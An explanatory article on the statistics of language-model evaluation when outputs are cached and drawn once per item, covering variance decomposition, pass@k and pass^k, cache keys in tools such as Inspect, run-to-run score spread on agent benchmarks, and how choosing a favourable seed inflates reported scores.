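# Evaluating language models from cached outputs and a single seed: what the results can and cannot show

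## What is a fixed-cache, single-seed evaluation, and why is it used?

In a fixed-cache, single-seed evaluation, a language model answers each question once, and researchers store the answers in a saved file, or cache, and base every later conclusion on them. Each question, prompt or task is called an item, and each stored answer is called a cached output. Researchers use this design because large models take time and money to produce answers, while rereading a file costs almost nothing. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, and one stored answer per item can't show that variation.

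### From a question to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position, until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

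$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A model and a prompt therefore define a probability distribution over answers, and any one answer is a single draw from it.

Two settings govern the draw. The model first gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$. Temperature, as Castillo (2025) explains in *Controlling randomness in LLMs*, scales these scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

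$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being drawn at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator used for the draw, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same answer. Small numerical differences can change the answer, even at temperature 0. Many evaluations also set top-p, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability.

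In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and repeated each request 15 or 30 times at temperature 1. In the median case, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies, so a single request would have had roughly a three-in-ten chance of returning a different answer. These requests have no right answer, so the figure does not apply to exam questions.

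An evaluation turns draws into a number through a chain of steps:

items → prompt template → model → decoding → stored output → scorer → average

The template wraps each item in instructions, for instance to reply with a single letter. Decoding is the choice of tokens under the settings just described, usually with a cap on length. The scorer is whatever turns the output into a score: an answer key, a program, a person, or a judge, meaning a second language model that grades the first. If $s(x_i, y_i)$ is the score of the answer to item $i$, the result over $n$ items is

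$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i, y_i)$$

A run is one complete pass over all the items, with one answer per item. A fixed cache freezes everything up to and including the stored output, so only the scorer and the way scores are averaged can change afterwards.

*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026), a study of whether the human share of AI-assisted writing can be measured, uses this design. Its models wrote one normal and one "attacked" answer per item, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, and the study recorded every seed. The error bars come from resampling the items 10,000 times without regenerating the answers. The study capped answers at 384 tokens and kept the ones that were cut off. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, hit the cap in 148 of 300 attacked news texts but only 50 of 300 normal ones. No scorer applied later can recover what the model would have written next, so scores computed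 from these cached texts partly reflect the cap.

The running example is an invented comparison with the same structure. Two models, A and B, each answer the same 500 items once at temperature 0.7, giving 1,000 answers, each a single draw. Every answer is marked right or wrong against an answer key. A gets 370 right (74%) and B gets 345 (69%), so A leads by five points. Because both models answered the same items, their results can be paired by item: both are right on 300 items, only A on 70, only B on 45, and neither on 85.

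### What the store can hold

In the running example, the store holds each model's own answers. Researchers call such text on-policy, meaning the model under study produced it in the condition under study. All other text is off-policy.

Some evaluations score only off-policy text, meaning text that the model being tested did not generate. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tests grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counts how often a model assigns the higher probability to the grammatical one. This measures a preference between two given sentences. A model could prefer the right form in every pair and still seldom write it unprompted.

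The cache may also hold the earlier part of an interaction. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026) tests assistants that look things up on maps, and it can feed them cached or simulated tool responses instead of querying a live service. This is replay, in which the model receives stored turns or actions and then produces something new. On 100 cases, the replayed and live versions gave broadly similar results. Results were slightly better with replay, which the study attributes to stored responses being cleaner than real ones. Replaying a conversation between a person and a model raises harder problems, because the person's replies would have depended on what the model wrote.

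A key-value cache differs from these stores because it holds intermediate calculations rather than answers. When two requests begin with the same text, the server can reuse its calculations for that text. Commercial providers sell this service under the name prompt caching. The model still generates a new answer for each request.

With a key-value cache, the model still generates a new output instead of returning a stored one, as an output cache does, but reusing the cache can change that output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 tool-use episodes with reuse on and off, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, turning reuse on changed 37.4% of episodes when the weights had 16-bit precision and 82.5% when they had four-bit precision, because the computer added the same numbers in a different order. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers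 changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

### Which seed?

"Single seed" is ambiguous, since at least three random processes in this field have seeds of their own.

A training seed controls the randomness in training, so training with a new seed produces a different model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained every model with three seeds. It reports the spread across seeds alongside each trained model's confidence interval, because the interval describes only that one model and the spread is needed to show whether a difference would persist after retraining.

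An answer-sampling seed affects a model's answers but not the model itself. *FindStatBench* (2026), a test of writing code for combinatorial mathematics, ran one Qwen model on 500 tasks with three such seeds at temperature 0.7 and found a standard deviation of 0.82 percentage points in task accuracy. From here on, "seed" alone means an answer-sampling seed.

Changing the item-generation seed changes the questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of reasoning about preferences, used three seeds to produce three sets of 1,440 tasks, on which GPT-6-Astra scored 92.85%, 93.19% and 91.67%. Each score comes from a single run on a different set of tasks, with one selected response per prompt, so the differences between the scores mix the effect of changing the tasks with random variation in the responses.

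Researchers can also use a single seed without choosing to. The serving software vLLM sets its seed to 0 by default, which keeps results consistent from run to run even above temperature zero. Three runs may therefore agree because they all used the same random draw. Other providers don't let researchers set a seed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Options* lists OpenAI, Google and Mistral among the providers that accept one, but not Anthropic. For a model from an unlisted provider, "single-seed" can only mean one random draw that researchers can't deliberately reproduce.

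### How caching works in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source evaluation framework that this British government body develops with Meridian Labs, shows how a cache decides when an old answer will do. By default Inspect runs each item once and stores nothing for reuse. When a researcher switches caching on, the software builds a key for every request and looks for a stored answer with the same key. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Caching*, the key has five parts:

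- the model's name and the base web address of the service
- the prompt, including any earlier messages
- the epoch number, "epoch" being Inspect's word for one of several repeated passes over the items
- the generation settings, such as temperature and top-p
- the tools available to the model and the rule for choosing among them

If all five match, Inspect returns the stored answer instead of calling the model. Stored answers expire after a week unless the researcher sets a different period or turns expiration off.

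The first part of the key, the model name, may not identify a single version, because many model names are aliases. For example, gpt-5.5 may point to one version today and an updated one next month, while the key stays the same. Suppose the researcher in the running example tests model A under an alias on 300 items on Monday. On Wednesday the provider moves the alias to a new version, and on Thursday the researcher extends the test to all 500 items with the cache still on. Inspect returns 300 cached answers from the old version and collects 200 from the new one, so the average mixes the two versions and doesn't describe either. The UK AI Security Institute recommends a dated name such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, which changes when the version does.

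Expiry settings have also had bugs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists fixes for two of them from 28 October: some caches that users had set never to expire expired after a week, and logs of such caches could show the one-week limit when read back. Someone using an earlier version might have received new answers in the second week while believing the outputs were fixed.

Including the epoch number in the cache key keeps repeated runs separate. If a researcher asks for five epochs, each item produces five different keys, and the model answers it five times. The option `per_epoch=False` removes the number, so all five requests for an item have the same key. Once the first answer is stored, the remaining requests return it. Model A then scores 74% in all five epochs, with a standard deviation of zero only because the answers were reused. An analyst who treated the 2,500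 answers as independent would also understate the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2.

The default setting still has a less obvious form of this problem. Epoch numbers separate the passes within one launch, but a second launch of the same evaluation within the week starts again at epoch 1 and reuses the first launch's answers. To generate new answers, a researcher has to turn off the cache or change part of the cache key.

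Other tools draw the line elsewhere:

- Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, builds the key from the prompt, model, provider, temperature and maximum length. It contains neither a run number nor a seed, so a request that differs only in its seed would match the old entry.
- NVIDIA's *Caching* describes a key computed from the whole request, again with no run number.
- DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, caches by default. DSPy's *Language Models* warns that repeating a call gives the same outputs, and to get a new one DSPy has users supply a fresh "rollout_id" and a temperature above zero.
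- The benchmark suite HELM has a field for the same purpose, which HELM's *Model request API* names "random". Each HELM result also records whether it came from the cache.
- lmms-eval's *Response Cache* takes the most cautious approach and never reuses an answer drawn above temperature zero. A second cache in the same package, which users switch on separately, identifies an answer only by its task and item within a model's folder, and so lacks that protection.

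A report that a team "ran the model five times" therefore means little unless the reader knows which tool and cache settings the team used.

### Why researchers store answers

The most obvious reason to cache outputs is cost. Researchers often revise a scorer after seeing the first results, and without a cache they would have to pay for every answer again with each revision. In Spark-LLM-Eval, as Mitra describes it, the first run fills the cache, and later changes of metric need no new answers from the model. Caching also saves time. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), a test of memory over long conversations, logs its responses so that researchers can try a stricter judge or a new judging prompt in minutes instead of hours.

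Stored outputs also let outsiders check the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Eval Logs* explains that Inspect's logs keep the input, output, target and score of every sample, so a sceptical reader can trace a headline percentage to individual answers and find any that a scorer misread. Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali (2026) take this further in *Inference Validation for Regulated AI*, though they test speed rather than answers. Their tool, Runway, files each measurement under a path that names the model, software version, hardware and workload, and it can rebuild a whole report without running anything. The drawback is that a repeated request returns the old number. Each configuration in their cached comparisons has one measurement and no confidence interval, so when a newer machine was slower in a single configuration, Akre and colleagues could not tell whether the effect was real.

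Using a fixed text also makes scorers easier to compare. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* gives an example in which four judge models grade the same log. Because all four read identical answers, any disagreement among them comes from the judging. If the model had written new answers for each judge, differences in the answers would also have affected the grades.

Stored answers also remain available after a provider updates or withdraws a model, and for a withdrawn model they are all that anyone can study. HELM timestamps each request because the system behind a service may change. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), a linguistic study, compared another team's stored essays from six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with newly generated text. It also reran one of the six, Mistral-7B, to check that its own set-up was comparable with the old one. Such a check requires at least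 one model that still runs.

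## What does one stored answer per question estimate?

In the running example, model A answered 370 of 500 items correctly, a score of 74%. That figure describes the stored answers exactly, and anyone who applies the same answer key to them will get it again. Readers usually take it to mean something broader. They may want to know how often model A gets these 500 items right over all the answers it could have given, or how often it gets questions of this kind right, including questions not on the test. Statisticians call the quantity a study aims to estimate its estimand. The stored 74% can serve as an estimate of either estimand, but its likely error depends on which one the reader means.

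### Two sources of variation

Write $A(x, \varepsilon)$ for model A's score on item $x$, where $\varepsilon$ stands for the random draw behind the answer. Averaging over all possible draws gives the item's success rate, $p(x) = \mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A(x,\varepsilon)]$. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the variance of a single score into a part that comes from the items and a part that comes from the draws:

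$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

These names come from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the same decomposition under more technical names. Data variance measures how much success rates differ from item to item. It produces data noise, the variation in a score that comes from testing on these items rather than others of the same kind. Prediction variance measures how much the scores on a single item vary from one answer to the next, averaged over the items. It produces prediction noise, the variation in a score that comes from the same model answering the same item differently each time.

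Data noise affects even a model that never changes an answer. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and another gets 52. With a different set of 100 questions, each count would typically change by about five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better.

When answers are simply right or wrong, an item with success rate $p_i$ has a prediction variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If $\bar p$ is the average success rate over $n$ items, the decomposition becomes

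$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The left-hand side depends only on the average. If researchers drew the items independently from the population they care about, one run gives an unbiased estimate of that average, and therefore a usable standard error for the total:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{500}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

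This puts the 95% confidence interval for model A at roughly 70% to 78%. The interval already includes prediction noise, even though the model answered each item only once, because each answer was a separate random draw. The same is true when the error bars for an average score come from resampling the stored items, as in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*. Neither method requires regenerating the answers to estimate the total uncertainty.

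Separating prediction variance from the rest of the total variance requires more than one answer per question. The usual estimate of prediction variance compares several answers to the same question and divides by the number of answers minus one. With one answer per question, there is nothing to compare and the divisor is zero.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose model C always solves 250 of the 500 items and never solves the other 250, while model D solves each item half the time. The models behave very differently, but one run of each gives nearly the same score.

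| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Score in one run | 50% | about 50% |
| Standard error from that run | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Data variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Prediction variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of the score on rerunning the same items | 0 | 2.2 points |
| Chance that two answers to one item get the same mark | 100% | 50% |
| Average chance of at least one success in five tries | 50% | 97% |
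| Average chance of success on all five tries | 50% | 3% |

Users could learn which questions to trust model C with, but not model D. Asking D again helps whenever the user can recognise a right answer. The scores from two runs of D would differ by more than three points about a third of the time, even with the same model and test.

Information about the items can recover part of the difference. If the 250 items that C solves are all algebra and the rest are all geometry, grouping the stored marks by topic will reveal the pattern. Without topic labels, either model's marks look like 500 coin tosses.

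Whether 2.2 points is the right standard error depends on whether the goal is to estimate accuracy on these 500 questions or on the wider population of questions. For these 500 alone, 2.2 points is correct for D but too high for C, whose 50% has no error. For the wider population, it is correct for both. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, draw the same distinction for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. More attempts can make the average on a fixed set of tasks arbitrarily precise, but uncertainty about tasks outside the set remains. Ten runs would cut D's standard error to 0.7 points but leave C's standard error for the wider population at 2.2.

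Milletarì and Kundu simulated what happens when an analyst counts every attempt as a new task. With 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling all 400 attempts gave 2.5 points, about a third of that. Pooling understated the error this much even though the attempts were fresh, not copies from a cache.

Miller works out a case between C and D. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, data variance is 1/12 and prediction variance is 1/6, so two-thirds of the total comes from the draws. Averaging several answers per question reduces only that part. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

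### When the standard error is too small

The formula above assumes that the items are independent of one another, which is false for many tests. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong together. Miller treats the questions about one passage as a cluster and corrects the standard error for it. In effect, the correction adds up each cluster's deviations from the average score before squaring them:

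$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, and the inner sum covers the questions in cluster $c$. If scores within a passage rise and fall together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On results from Anthropic's models, it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which poses each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. It grew only slightly on RACE-H, another reading test, from 0.46 to 0.51.

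The formula also relies on averages following a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that this approach suits tests with thousands of items but understates the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred. If the test's designers chose the items by hand, the items may not represent any wider population, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that no number of reruns can correct this.

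### What a single answer leaves open

A single answer reveals very little about how likely a model is to solve an individual item. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, shows three programming problems that the model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. One attempt at each would most likely produce one success and two indistinguishable failures. With 100 attempts at each, the model would almost certainly solve the 0.17 problem at least once, and would have about a 39% chance of solving the 0.005 problem.

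Two measures describe what happens over several tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds, averaged over items. It suits work such as programming, where tests can pick out a right answer. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ tries succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time. If a model gives $m$ answers to an item and $c$ of them are right, the unbiased estimates for that item are

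$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The binomial coefficients count the ways to choose $k$ of the $m$ answers. The fraction on the left is therefore the share of those choices with no right answer, and the fraction on the right is the share with only right answers. Both formulas need at least $k$ answers per item. With one stored answer per item, they work only for $k=1$, where both equal the ordinary score, pass@1. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers on agents report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

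Adding more items doesn't make up for having too few answers per item. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that when items are drawn at random from a population, $m$ answers per item reveal only the averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^m$, where $p$ is an item's success rate, even with unlimited items. One answer per item therefore reveals the average success rate but nothing else about how success rates vary. A second answer adds the average of $p^2$, which is how often both answers are right, and this is enough to separate data variance from prediction variance. Pass@k depends on powers up to $p^k$, so $m$ answers per item can't determine it for any $k$ above $m$, except in special cases such as an average success rate of exactly 0 or 1.

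One stored answer per question still limits what pass@k can be. If a model fails on a share $f$ of items on the first try, the share it fails on in all $k$ tries lies between $f^k$ and $f$. The lower end applies if every item is equally hard, and the upper end applies if the model always or never gets a given item right. Model A has $f = 0.26$. Ignoring sampling error, its pass@5 could be anywhere from 74% to 99.9%, and its pass^5 could likewise be anywhere from 22% to 74%. Two tempting shortcuts for estimating pass^5 give the ends of its range. Raising the overall score to the fifth power gives 22%, and treating each stored mark as that item's true success rate gives 74%.

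Real results fall well inside such ranges. Codex solved 28.8% of its 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% within 100 samples. If every problem had been equally hard, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on a single try about 61% of the time and on all eight tries about 25% of the time. Given only the 61%, the rate for all eight tries could have been anywhere between 2% and 61%.

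Collecting several answers per item narrows the range of possible values, though sometimes not by much. Singh and Singh took public results with 10,000 answers per problem and calculated how precisely 16 answers per problem could have determined the failure rate after 1,000 tries. Even with unlimited problems, that rate remained uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of their four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst.

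### Rare behaviour

Safety tests often look for something that should almost never happen, such as a model giving instructions for making a poison. Suppose 500 stored outputs contain no such case. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on medical trials, give the upper limit for an event that never occurred in $n$ independent observations. The limit $\pi_u$ is the rate at which $n$ clean observations would have a probability of only $\alpha$:

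$$(1-\pi_u)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_u = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

At 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), if none of 500 outputs is bad, the upper limit on the average rate of bad outputs is about 0.6% for the kind of prompts in the test. A true rate just below that limit would still mean almost 6,000 bad outputs in a million requests.

The store holds one answer per prompt, so $n=1$ for any single prompt, and a clean answer puts the upper limit on that prompt's rate of bad behaviour at 95%. Lowering the limit to 0.6% would take 500 clean answers to the same prompt.

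The average also doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. An average rate of 0.5% could mean that every prompt has a 0.5% chance of a bad answer, or that one prompt in 200 always gets one. In either case, if the prompts are a random sample, a test with one answer to each of 500 prompts has about an 8% chance of finding no bad answers. The right response differs because a developer could find and block a few dangerous prompts but could not block every prompt.

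In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled the same requests repeatedly and found that many had a small but non-zero probability of producing harmful output, often below 1%. For some requests that a model usually refused, it occasionally gave useful instructions. A prompt that produces harmful output 0.5% of the time has a 99.3% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 tries, but a single stored answer would almost always show a refusal.

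The same gap can affect comparisons between models. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested models on about 90 safety prompts, first with three answers per prompt and then with many more. Models with similar scores on the short test could have substantially different failure rates on the long one. Some of that difference may come from temperature, since the short test used only temperature zero and the long one also used 0.5 and 0.8. The study counted gibberish as well as harmful answers as failures. Regardless of these results, Broadwater's logical point holds that a single refusal can't distinguish a model that always refuses from one that would sometimes comply.

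### Why comparing models on the same items helps

A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and then averages the differences. The variance of one such difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}[A-B] = \operatorname{Var}[A] + \operatorname{Var}[B] - 2\operatorname{Cov}[A,B]$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Their random draws are independent given the item, so the covariance comes entirely from shared item difficulty. Pairing therefore removes the data noise that the models have in common but leaves the prediction noise of both.

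In the running example, model A leads model B by five points. Treating the two scores as results from separate tests gives the lead a standard error of 2.9 points. Pairing the scores by item reduces that to 2.1 points and requires no new data, since the store already records which items each model solved.

One stored answer per question doesn't show why the models disagree on a particular item. Only A solved 70 of the items and only B solved 45, but these lists don't identify each model's strengths. Even two runs of the same model, D, would disagree on about 250 of 500 items. Someone who reads through the 70 items to find out what A does better may therefore be studying differences that are partly due to luck.

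Wang applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests of correctness. For pairs with similar scores, the variance of the difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score alone:

$$\operatorname{Var}[A-B] \approx \operatorname{Var}[A] = \bar p(1-\bar p)$$

Readers can use this to check published results quickly, because it needs only a score and the number of items. For the running example, it gives a standard error of 2.0 points, close to the 2.1 from the full calculation.

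Wang explains the rule with a theoretical model in which success rates follow a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, with many items near 0% or 100% and fewer in between. Data variance and prediction variance then each make up half of a language model's total variance. If two language models have the same success rate on every item, subtracting their scores cancels the data variance, and their prediction variances add up to the total variance of one model.

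Wang also calculates how much pairing and averaging can help on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex. The figures assume models that solve about half the problems. "Averaging" means scoring each problem by the mean over many answers instead of by one answer. The last column gives the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

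| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

With one stored answer per question, an evaluator can compare two models on the same questions but can't average over several answers to each one. On HumanEval, a lead of less than about eight points would therefore not be statistically significant. With many answers per problem, a lead of two to four points could be significant.

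Averaging helps this much because prediction noise is usually the larger part of the noise that remains after pairing. Wang had around 1,000 answers per problem from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The standard error from data noise there was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth of that from prediction noise for two training runs that began from the same saved model and were tested on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Pairing removes more data noise when two models are more similar, because their success rates match more closely.

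One exception is CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang's measurements cover only tests of correctness and are not corrected for clusters, so they may not apply to other kinds of evaluation, such as ratings of writing quality.

### Errors that a whole run shares

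Everything so far assumes that each item brings its own independent error, and that the errors partly cancel as the number of items grows. Some errors affect the whole run at once. A prompt template may confuse the model about the answer format. An answer key may reject "B." when it expects "B", or a judge may be too lenient. If $u$ is the resulting shift in the score, the variance of the average becomes

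$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}}{n} + \operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Adding items shrinks the fraction but not the last term. If the choice among several reasonable templates shifts model A's score with a standard deviation of two points, the combined standard error with 500 items is 2.8 points. With 50,000 items, the part from sampling items falls to 0.2 points, but the combined standard error is still 2.0. A single run contains only one value of $u$, so neither the formula for the standard error nor resampling the items can detect the variation between templates.

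Pairing cancels a shared error only if it affects models A and B equally. The difference between their scores barely changes when an answer key marks five items wrongly for both models, but it shifts directly when a template suits A's training better than B's.

The training seed works the same way, because one training run produces the model that answers every item. Wang points out that averaging over items reduces the noise from answer sampling, because each item gets a separate draw, but doesn't reduce the noise from training seeds in the same way. In a comparison of models that differed only in training seed, significant differences appeared more often than chance would predict on the question set nq, and less often on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings.

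Repeated tries can share errors too. Suppose an agent succeeds whenever an outside service is working, and the service works on three days out of four. Eight independent tries would all succeed about 10% of the time, but eight tries on the same day would all succeed 75% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a shared hidden condition like this can raise pass^k above the value that independence implies but cannot lower it, and recommends investigating any large gap before treating the tries as separate evidence. In this example, eight tries on one day carry no more information about the agent's long-run success rate than one try does.

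## How much do scores change when the evaluation is run again?

Running an evaluation again on the same items measures prediction noise directly. In published studies, the standard deviation of an unchanged system's scores across repeated runs has ranged from under 0.1 points on a very large question set to almost 9 points on a set of 30 problems. Most of that difference comes from the number of items.

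### Agents that work in many steps

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the fix. The study paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results. It ran each pairing ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developers suggest, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

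The lowest and highest scores from ten runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 23.9%, but individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A team that compared the lowest of these runs with the highest could mistake the five-point difference for an improvement.

The range of scores tends to widen as researchers add runs, so the standard deviation is a fairer way to compare studies. In this study, it was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by at least two points about a third of the time. According to the study, an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement requires about nine runs of each agent if the improvement is two points, and 36 if it is one point.

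Runs of the same task diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0, in the simpler of the two scaffolds, the median position of the first differing token was 5. Every command affects what the agent sees afterwards, so a small difference can grow.

In one case, Qwen3-32B tried twice, at temperature zero, to add a method to a class in Django, a library for building websites. The two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, then one went on to "search for" the class and the other to "check" the source code. The run that wrote "search for" looked in a single file, put the method in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Scores at temperature zero varied about as much as at the higher temperatures, for reasons the next section explains.

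The study included ten attempts at every task, which also allowed estimates of results over several tries. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries (pass@5), and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). So on about 37% of tasks (52.9% minus 15.5%), some of the five tries succeeded and others failed.

Devstral-2, a stronger model, was more consistent in the simpler scaffold. It solved 63.5% of tasks on one try, 76.2% in at least one of five tries (pass@5) and 49.1% in all five (pass^5). The scaffold also mattered. In R2E-Gym at temperature zero, Devstral-2's score rose 24.9 points with five tries instead of one, the largest gain in the study.

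Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found a much wider spread on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that agents carry out with a large collection of software tools. They ran the same evaluation 23 times on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. Its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

These reruns repeated the scoring as well as the agent's work. In every run, a language model wrote new grading criteria for each task and then judged the agent against them. The 18.9-point range therefore includes variation from both the agent and the scoring, and the audit does not separate the two.

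### When a second run changes the ranking

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, studied how this variation affects rankings. They compared ten prompting strategies on one model, and 12 models with one plain prompt, on six tasks with 30 runs of each combination. Some strategies ask for step-by-step reasoning, while others search through alternative partial solutions.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model did so in 88%. Running each of the two strategies once would therefore have failed to identify the better one almost a quarter of the time. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both strategies, a 77% win rate corresponds to a true lead of about one standard deviation of the scores across runs.

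In the same study, Potatmitis and colleagues found that shifts affecting a whole run accounted for only about 1% of the variation in individual item scores, which seems to conflict with the results above. But roughly a quarter of the variation remained after they allowed for tasks, systems, items, whole-run shifts and the number of tokens used. This remainder includes run-to-run changes in one system's score on one item, which is the prediction noise described in the previous section. Averaging over items reduces it, but the differences between competing systems' averages can also be very small.

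Such reversals are most likely on small tests. AIME'24, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated published models on AIME'24 with ten seeds each. Their baseline, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

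Another team had trained this baseline further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It released three models under the name Open-RS and reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other tests. In the re-evaluation, the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement over the baseline.

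DeepScaleR, which started from the same baseline, did improve on it by eight points, averaging 37.0% with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Even so, if each model had been run only once, the baseline would have matched or beaten DeepScaleR about 15% of the time. Comparing single runs can therefore miss a real gain as well as show a false one.

### Choosing a favourable seed

When scores vary widely between runs, developers can raise a reported score by choosing which run to report. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives 64 single-run scores for each of four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill. On AIME'24, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 31.2%, with runs from 20.0% to 43.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.4%, with runs from 36.7% to 70.0%. The smaller model's best run beat the larger model's worst, even though the larger model's average was 23 points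 higher.

The small model's 64 scores have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so the best of ten runs would score about nine points above the model's true average. On SWE-bench Verified, where the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the best of ten would score about 2.3 points above the true average.

This can happen without any intent to mislead. A developer who tries ten prompts or settings, runs each once and keeps the highest-scoring one gets the same boost, even if the settings make no difference. Zhu and colleagues show how large the effect can be, but not that any particular team picked its seed to get a higher score.

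Repeating a run under one fixed seed does not remove the effect of chance on the score. Zhu and colleagues chose 16 seeds at random and ran each test up to 16 times under each seed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the results stopped changing after one or two passes, so later passes added no information. Its averages on AIME'24 still ranged from 18.3% to 36.7% across the seeds. The 14-billion-parameter model's results kept changing from pass to pass, but its averages on AIME'25 ranged from 38.8% to 58.5%. Independent passes would have given averages within about five points of one another.

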